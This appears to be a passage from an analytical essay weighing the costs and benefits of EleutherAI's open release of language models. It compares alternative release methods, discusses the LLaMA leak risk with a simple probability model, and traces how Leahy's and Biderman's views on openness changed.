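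Pythia's largest model was smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B. By the time Pythia was released, anyone could download much bigger models from other developers, and EleutherAI could help researchers more by carefully controlling the training than by adding parameters.

Research on memorisation kept using EleutherAI's models long after hobbyists had moved on. According to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the subject, Pythia and GPT-Neo were the most used model families in such studies, and the Pile was the most common dataset. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) shows why. It tested Pythia alongside Meta's OPT and first Llama models, but ran most of its main experiments on Pythia because Meta had not fully disclosed its models' training data.

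Researchers were still using GPT-Neo three years after its release, although it was a weak model even when it was new. This supports EleutherAI's defenders in a way that the dates of competing models do not. A model quickly loses value to a company once a better one comes out, but it can stay useful for studying training text for years, as long as few other developers publish their training text.

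The survey covers only memorisation, and it dates from October 2024. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have had much stronger open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Anyone studying how a model follows instructions, refuses requests or reasons through a long problem has good reason to use one of those, because EleutherAI did not train its early models or Pythia for these tasks. Pythia remains useful for studies that depend on knowing the training text or observing a model as it learns. How often safety researchers now choose it over the newer families is uncertain.

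### EleutherAI's own safety research

Critics in the AI safety community accepted that other people had done valuable work with EleutherAI's models, and mentioned that Jacob Steinhardt's university laboratory used GPT-J widely. But they thought that most of what EleutherAI itself published under Leahy was capabilities research, and that its alignment research was of mixed quality.

The early alignment work was modest. It included a 2021 post by Leo Gao on why a model trained to imitate people can be wrong about how certain it should be, and another post by Gao and three others on whether language models could solve a hard problem by splitting it into easier ones. Both were exploratory pieces by volunteers who were spending much of their time building models.

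Critics suspected that sponsors influenced EleutherAI's priorities, since a company like CoreWeave had more reason to want a larger model than an alignment paper. Leahy instead pointed to the difficulty of organising volunteers, which he compared to herding cats. He said that dull but necessary jobs often went undone because people were working in their free time. He started Conjecture partly because his attempts to do research at EleutherAI weren't working.

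EleutherAI did more substantial safety research after it hired staff. Together with academics and FAR AI, a safety research organisation, it developed the tuned lens, which improves on nostalgebraist's method. For each layer, researchers train a small translator that turns the model's internal numbers into a readable guess at the next token. Other projects tried to find out what a model internally treats as true, even when its answers contradict this, and to separate its internal numbers into features that people can recognise.

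It isn't always clear how much of this research to credit to EleutherAI. When the group listed the paper on recognisable features among its achievements, another researcher objected that people at Apollo Research, a different safety organisation, had done most of the work. EleutherAI replied that the project had moved to its chat server early and that three of the five authors had chosen to list EleutherAI as their affiliation. The group now names interpretability and alignment research on open models as one of its main aims.

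### Two funding decisions

The Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants to reduce long-term risks such as those from AI, turned down EleutherAI because its work looked mostly like capabilities research.

Some people around EleutherAI apparently came to believe that Open Philanthropy had refused the grant because it did not want to fund such early, exploratory alignment research. According to the fund's evaluator, Open Philanthropy had never considered a grant. An Open Philanthropy employee had helped assess the application, but only as a member of the smaller fund.

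Open Philanthropy later recommended $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose, who led EleutherAI's interpretability research, and for researchers Belrose would hire. EleutherAI had presented its work on the tuned lens and related projects, and described applying as very easy.

The two decisions are consistent. The Long-Term Future Fund did not want to support a group whose main project was building large models, and Open Philanthropy supported one researcher's plan to study them. Open Philanthropy's grant is good evidence that a major safety funder valued EleutherAI's later research. It is little evidence about whether publishing GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B had been a good idea, since Belrose's team could also have studied models from Meta or BigScience.

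### Whether research was the main effect

Biderman told the Senate that "hundreds of researchers around the world" had used EleutherAI's first three models to study how language models behave. The statement links to four example papers, including those by Meng, Carlini and Razeghi and their colleagues, but does not specify how many of the researchers were working on safety.

Measured by number of users, the models were used mainly for entertainment, and safety researchers were a small minority. Chai's GPT-J chatbots alone had about 100,000 users a day in early 2023, by the lower of the company's figures.

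The share of researchers who worked on safety depends on what counts as safety research. Hobbhahn and Räuker estimated that about one in 100 AI papers in general were about safety. The share was probably higher among people who used EleutherAI's models, because these suited interpretability and memorisation research unusually well. The studies of truthfulness and fact editing qualify most clearly if safety means preventing AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions, and all four studies qualify if it also includes privacy and reliable testing.

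Counting people may be the wrong way to measure this, because one good study can change how every developer trains its models, while 100,000 conversations with a chatbot may matter little to anyone else. But defenders would then need to show that the studies changed something, which is harder. For example, Carlini and colleagues recommended removing duplicate passages from training text, but earlier researchers had already shown that this reduces memorisation. Black and colleagues found that among developers of larger models that had described their data in enough detail, all but OpenAI (for GPT-3) and AI21 (for its own large model) were already removing duplicates. EleutherAI had not removed them from the Pile.

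EleutherAI may have done as much for safety by drawing people into the field as by releasing models. Leahy said that five of its core members changed jobs because of the group, four of them to work on alignment. He also said he knew several professors who came to EleutherAI out of interest in large models and became convinced that alignment mattered. He said his own understanding of language models came mostly from building and closely examining them. The group could have had much of this influence without publishing the weights, although fewer people might have joined a project that kept its models private.

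## Other ways to release, and attempts to weigh the outcome

Researchers who study a model's internals need its weights, but EleutherAI could have given the weights only to them. Before EleutherAI released GPT-J-6B, OpenAI had already tried narrower kinds of release, publishing GPT-2 in stages and selling access to GPT-3 through an API. In 2022 Meta offered its largest OPT model only to approved researchers, and BigScience attached conditions to BLOOM's licence.

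None of these methods would have restricted access to such models for long, since Meta released comparable ones within about six months of GPT-J-6B and about three months of GPT-NeoX-20B. A narrower release was therefore worthwhile only if it hindered researchers very little.

EleutherAI could also have restricted some artefacts and published others. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture for a Harvard course on AI safety, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. EleutherAI published all three. It could have released the Pile and its smallest models and withheld GPT-J-6B. Chai would have had to wait for another model, and researchers would still have had much of what they needed to study memorisation. But the Pile was also useful to developers such as Meta, so withholding only GPT-J-6B would have held back users more than competitors.

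| Method | Example | Research it allows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | GPT-2, 2019 | All kinds, but later for the largest model | Others publish a copy, or misuse starts after the last stage |
| Approved researchers only | OPT-175B, 2022 | All kinds, for those who get in | Somebody leaks the weights |
| Licence with use limits | BLOOM, 2022 | All kinds | Some people ignore the licence |
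| API | GPT-3, from 2020 | Mostly studies of what the model writes | The owner limits or withdraws access |

### Staged release

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps during 2019, releasing the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. It spaced out the releases to watch for misuse and to give others time to prepare, for instance by building software that detects machine-written text. When it published the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

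Shevlane argues that staged release depends on coordination, because anyone else who can train the model can cut the delay short. Leahy nearly did so in 2019. In June, while still an undergraduate, he announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2. He published his training code and some smaller models in July, but withheld the largest until 13 November, about a week after OpenAI released its own. His model was weaker than even the smallest GPT-2, so the public lost little by waiting. The code may have mattered more, since someone with more computing power could have used it to train a better copy.

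EleutherAI would have had less trouble with coordination in June 2021, because nobody else published a comparable English model for six months. But it probably would not have learned much by waiting. If it had held GPT-J-6B back for nine months, as OpenAI did with the full GPT-2, the wait would have ended in March 2022, before Kilcher announced GPT-4chan in June 2022 and before the death in Belgium and WormGPT came to light in 2023. Few people would have misused the smaller GPT-Neo models in the meantime, and EleutherAI might well have reached the same reassuring conclusion as OpenAI.

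In a loose sense, EleutherAI released its models in stages, since they grew from 2.7 billion to 20 billion parameters in under eleven months. But hardware determined the schedule, and a group of volunteers could not easily monitor how people used each model before it released the next.

### Approved researchers and the LLaMA leak

Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply to Meta for OPT-175B. Once approved, they could inspect and alter the model as freely as if they had downloaded it from a public site. The studies of truthfulness, fact editing, memorisation and arithmetic all came from researchers at universities or AI companies, who would probably have qualified for GPT-J-6B if it had been released on the same terms.

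If access had depended on an applicant's employer, Nostalgebraist, who blogs under a pseudonym, might not have received it. Neither might many of EleutherAI's own members, who were software engineers and hobbyists with no research post. EleutherAI could have judged applicants by their plans instead, but someone would have had to read the applications, and Leahy said its volunteers tended to leave dull work undone.

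LLaMA is the hard case for this method. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 and, as with OPT-175B, offered the weights to researchers who applied. On 3 March somebody posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download them through a file-sharing network. Meta could ask websites to remove copies but could not get the weights back. People still cite the leak in arguments about open models. For example, a news report about it is on the reading list for *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, an interview with an AI governance researcher on the podcast Hear This Idea. Lambert starts his timeline of key open-weight models with LLaMA, although Meta had not offered it to the general public. The next entry is Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023 for commercial use as well as research.

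A leak becomes much more likely as the number of recipients grows. If each of n recipients has the same independent chance p of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each recipient of a model independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5% with 50 recipients and 63% with 1,000. If each recipient's chance is 1 in 100, the chance of a leak is 39% even with 50 recipients. These per-recipient chances are invented, but they show why a developer might safely share a model with a few laboratories and still fail to keep it within a whole research field. Biderman told the Senate that hundreds of researchers had used EleutherAI's first three models. With 300 recipients, the chance of a leak would be 26% at the lower per-recipient chance and 95% at the higher one.

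File size also matters. At two bytes per parameter, OPT-175B is about 350 gigabytes, and hardly anyone could run it at home. The smallest LLaMA is about 13 gigabytes and GPT-J-6B about 12, so GPT-J-6B would have been just as easy to pass around. But LLaMA appeared three months after ChatGPT, when a great many people wanted a chatbot of their own. Far fewer people would have looked for a leaked copy of GPT-J-6B in the summer of 2021, and the restriction needed to last only until December.

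Meta's licence terms still had some effect after LLaMA's weights leaked. Nomic AI rebuilt its assistant on GPT-J because LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use. Restricted access therefore deterred law-abiding companies for longer than it deterred hobbyists.

### Licences that limit use

BLOOM's licence lets anyone download the model but forbids certain uses, such as harassing people, giving medical advice or publishing machine-written text without saying so. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same limits, but these terms restrict researchers very little.

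EleutherAI's licences for GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B had no such limits, and its advice about unsuitable uses was not binding. If EleutherAI had used BLOOM's terms, Kilcher would have broken them when his accounts posted on 4chan without disclosing that a program wrote the messages. Hugging Face would then have had a simple reason to remove his model, but he had already run the accounts before he published it. WormGPT's developer was selling a tool to criminals and would probably not have worried about breaching copyright terms.

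Chai is a more useful test because it was a registered company that could be sued. But its users knew they were talking to a machine, and BLOOM's licence does not clearly forbid a companion chatbot. Even if Chai had clearly breached such a licence, EleutherAI would have had to discover the breach and pay for a lawsuit. A licence like BLOOM's would have been easy to adopt and better than unenforceable advice, but it would have had a modest effect on the cases that people worry about most.

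### Research through an API

Shevlane considers both the scope of researchers' access to GPT-3 (how many people had it) and its depth (how much they could see and change). An API could give deep access by returning the numbers a model computes at each layer, or by letting researchers alter them partway through a calculation. Meng and colleagues could have done much of their work through such a service. OpenAI did not offer one, and EleutherAI would have needed engineers on call and a constant supply of donated computing to run one.

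An API is better than a download for research on how people use a model. The model's owner can see what people ask it to do, and could share that information with researchers in a form that protects users' privacy. Shevlane calls the lack of such research on GPT-3 a missed opportunity. Once people have a model on their own machines, nobody can collect these records, which is partly why the evidence about how people used GPT-J consists mostly of anecdotes and company statements.

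The drawback is that the research can continue only while the model's owner cooperates. OpenAI shut down the original Ada, Babbage, Curie and Da Vinci models in January 2024, so outsiders can no longer repeat the tests that Black and colleagues ran on them, though they can still repeat the tests on GPT-NeoX-20B.

### The charge of an "unforced error"

In 2023 critics in the AI safety community wrote that EleutherAI had made "an unforced error" by making no gesture towards publication norms, such as giving vetted researchers early access. They added that several people, including Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, had privately warned Leahy and EleutherAI that an open-source collective would be hard to control.

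The critics found Leahy's arguments for releasing models plausible and accepted that people still disagreed about whether releasing models nearer to the frontier did more good than harm. They were confident only that developers should not publish the weights of sufficiently capable models, and they worried that an enthusiastic message about openness would make that harder to achieve.

EleutherAI could have staged the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, because it did delay the weights for seven days to thank the donors of its computing power. In its announcement, EleutherAI said it hoped the model would help research on the safe use of AI, and invited anyone interested in such work to get in touch. It could have sent those people the weights during that week and made everyone else wait a month or two longer.

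The critics are right that this would have had few downsides. It would also have prevented little, since FairSeq 13B was already public and OPT followed in May. The main benefit would have been to strengthen the norm of restricting access, and the evidence on norms is mixed. In 2019, AI21 and Leahy followed OpenAI's lead with GPT-2, but others did not. Meta restricted OPT-175B even though EleutherAI had released GPT-NeoX-20B openly three months earlier.

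By 2022 EleutherAI also had less freedom than the charge implies. It had agreed with CoreWeave the year before to train a large model and publish the weights, so restricting access would have meant breaking a promise to its sponsor. Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed Leahy in 2022, made a similar point about the volunteers. He asked what the leaders could do once thousands of people had joined the server and some had worked for months on an open model, besides deleting the server or telling everyone that the model would stay private. A reader replied that this kind of momentum is an important way people end up creating large risks. If so, a group should decide how it will release a model before it recruits volunteers and sponsors to build it.

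### Trazzi's tally

Trazzi also tried to add up EleutherAI's good and bad effects on the effort to align AI. On Trazzi's scale, −1 is the harm OpenAI did by publishing the GPT-3 paper, and +1 is a benefit large enough to cancel it. Trazzi gave each effect a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| Effect | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
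| Making machine-learning researchers more interested in scale | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Harm from future open models built with the same infrastructure | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Making machine-learning researchers more interested in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Four of five core members moving into alignment work | 0.25 | 1 |
| Making alignment researchers more interested in existing kinds of AI system | 0.1 | 0.5 |
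| Creating a place where both groups talk and alignment has high status | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **−1** | **3.275** |

Trazzi added the low ends and the high ends separately, gave the result as an 80% range, and concluded that EleutherAI was plausibly good on balance. The sums are correct, but they don't form an 80% range, as Trazzi admitted in passing. The total reaches −1 only if all eight effects are at their low ends. If the ranges are symmetric, each effect has a 10% chance of being that low or lower. If the effects are also independent, the chance that all eight are that low is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. Usually some effects would turn out worse than expected and others better, and the errors would partly cancel.

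For independent effects with roughly bell-shaped uncertainty, the ranges combine like this:

1. Add the midpoints of the eight ranges. They come to 1.14.
2. Take half the width of each range, square it, and add up the squares. They come to 0.71.
3. Take the square root, which is 0.84. This is half the width of the combined range.

The 80% range is then 1.14 ± 0.84, or roughly 0.3 to 2.0. On the same assumptions, Trazzi's range of −1 to 3.275 would have about a 99.9% chance of containing the true total.

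The corrected range is entirely above zero, which looks even better for EleutherAI, but it assumes that the effects are independent. That is unlikely, because all four positive entries depend on whether drawing people into alignment research makes AI safer. If one is too high, the others probably are too. If those four always rise and fall together, the combined range widens to about −0.2 to 2.5.

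The positive entries also overlap. A researcher who joined the server, became interested in alignment and changed jobs could count towards three of them. Leaving out the entry for the shared meeting place and again treating the remaining effects as independent gives a range of about −0.2 to 1.4.

All four positive entries concern people and their careers, and without them the combined range is about −1.5 to −0.4. Trazzi rated the release of GPT-J at −0.4 to 0.2, counting against it that it was easy to fine-tune, and in its favor that leading laboratories supposedly had better models and that safety researchers used it. By these estimates, EleutherAI did good by bringing people together and some harm through its releases. The tally therefore supports the releases only if people would not have joined a group that kept its models private. Some surely would have stayed away, but Trazzi did not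 estimate how many.

Trazzi may have rated the harms too high. Cottier thought that knowledge of GPT-3 had sped up Google and DeepMind by about six months. If those six months count as one unit of harm, Trazzi's range for the Pile equals 0.6 to 2.4 months, and the worst case for GPT-J also equals 2.4 months. Cottier's estimate for wide access to OPT and BLOOM was half a month, even though these models were larger. But harm may not be proportional to time saved, and Cottier's figures are rough too.

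Leahy's view that the paper did 99% of the damage would leave only about 0.01 units for everybody who came afterwards. Trazzi's lowest estimate for the Pile alone is ten times that, and Trazzi was not a hostile judge, having talked for hours with Leahy and with one of the people who worked on GPT-J.

Later events have changed some of the table's entries. The largest possible harm it listed came from future open models, but EleutherAI never trained a model larger than GPT-NeoX-20B from scratch. Other groups used its training code, but none of the resulting models came near the frontier. The table also has no entry for Stability AI, which the critics of 2023 considered EleutherAI's main contribution to the AI race, and no separate entry for GPT-NeoX-20B, whose weights were already public.

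### How Leahy's views changed

Leahy said in 2022 that releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake", but he also gave two reasons for thinking it was not. Other people had done good research with the models, and what he had learned from building them had helped him set up Conjecture. Only the first is a reason to publish the weights, since he would have learned much the same from training a model and keeping it private.

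Conjecture, which Leahy led, made secrecy the default and planned to decide case by case whether to publish models. Critics called this one of the strictest policies at any AI company, and stricter than they would have recommended, but doubted it would last because Leahy could overturn it. They also saw a pattern of inconsistency, because he had planned to release his GPT-2 copy and then held it back, and had argued for open release in 2021 but later favoured secrecy.

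Leahy denied any deep shift. He said EleutherAI had never believed that people should publish everything, only that there were particular reasons to publish certain models. He strongly disagreed with other open-source groups that did believe this, some of which had split off from EleutherAI. EleutherAI had kept some discoveries secret while he was there, which partly supports his account. But the default had changed, because a researcher at Conjecture had to make a case for publishing, while a volunteer at EleutherAI who wanted to keep a model private would have had to argue against the group's purpose.

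He wanted people to be able to object to publication without damaging their careers. As an example, he said he had heard that DeepMind's safety teams opposed publishing its 2022 study on training smaller models on more text, and met strong resistance from colleagues working on capabilities. If this hearsay is true, the objectors had a good case, because the study made GPT-3 much cheaper to match.

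In later online comments, Leahy turned to regulation, which he thought was the most likely way to gain significant time. He favoured a legal limit on the compute used in any training run, and mentioned global moratoria and strict liability as other options. Under his version of strict liability, both developers and users would be criminally liable for any damage their models caused. A compute limit anywhere near the frontier would not have affected EleutherAI, but the liability rule might have stopped it from publishing anything, because GPT-J's developers would have been criminally liable for damage other people caused with WormGPT.

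He also rejected the common argument for openness that more information is good in itself. When another commenter held him to an old podcast remark, he answered that he thinks aloud on podcasts and changes his mind often. His 2022 comment about GPT-J is likewise best read as an opinion he held at the time.

### How Biderman's views changed

Biderman stayed with EleutherAI and became its executive director. In May 2023 Biderman told The Changelog, a software podcast, that the group had started training large language models mostly because its members wanted to study them, and that the AI world needed help from the wider open-source community. By then EleutherAI was publishing Pythia, which it had designed for research. Biderman was no longer trying to build the largest open model possible but still published model weights.

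Two years later Biderman was working on what an open model should contain. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) describes a project with the British government's AI Security Institute, led by Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper. The researchers removed risky information from a model's training text before training. This safeguard was harder to tamper with than those added afterwards, and the model's general performance did not noticeably suffer. Developers could therefore make an open model somewhat safer without deciding who may download it.

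Filtering would have done little to prevent the known misuse of EleutherAI's early models. Kilcher supplied the offensive posts himself when he fine-tuned GPT-J, and writing a phishing email takes no specialised knowledge. Filtering suits misuse that depends on specialised facts, such as how to make a biological weapon. GPT-J was too weak to help much with that kind of misuse, but a far more capable open model might.

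In August 2026, on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, Biderman took a stricter position on frontier models than the GPT-NeoX-20B paper had four years earlier. Biderman said that nobody should be developing them if the aim is to make the world as safe as possible. Biderman had long expected faster progress than most people did, but was still surprised by its recent speed. Biderman thought the way to a safer world was to make AI systems less agentic, meaning less able to pursue goals on their own.

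Biderman was much less worried about wide access. In cybersecurity, Biderman saw no reason to think that wide access would help attackers more than defenders in the long run, and said experience showed that giving defenders such tools makes the world more secure on average. Biderman also linked the subject to democracy and to countries' use of technology exports to gain power over others.

Someone can consistently oppose frontier development and support open access if the main danger comes from building more capable systems, and much less from how many people have the existing ones. Leahy is also concerned about building more capable systems, but his liability rule would restrict publication too. Biderman's argument about cybersecurity does not account for timing. Defenders may benefit more than attackers in the long run but still suffer for several months if attackers adopt a new model faster,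 and GPT-J could have brought diffusion forward by about that long at most.
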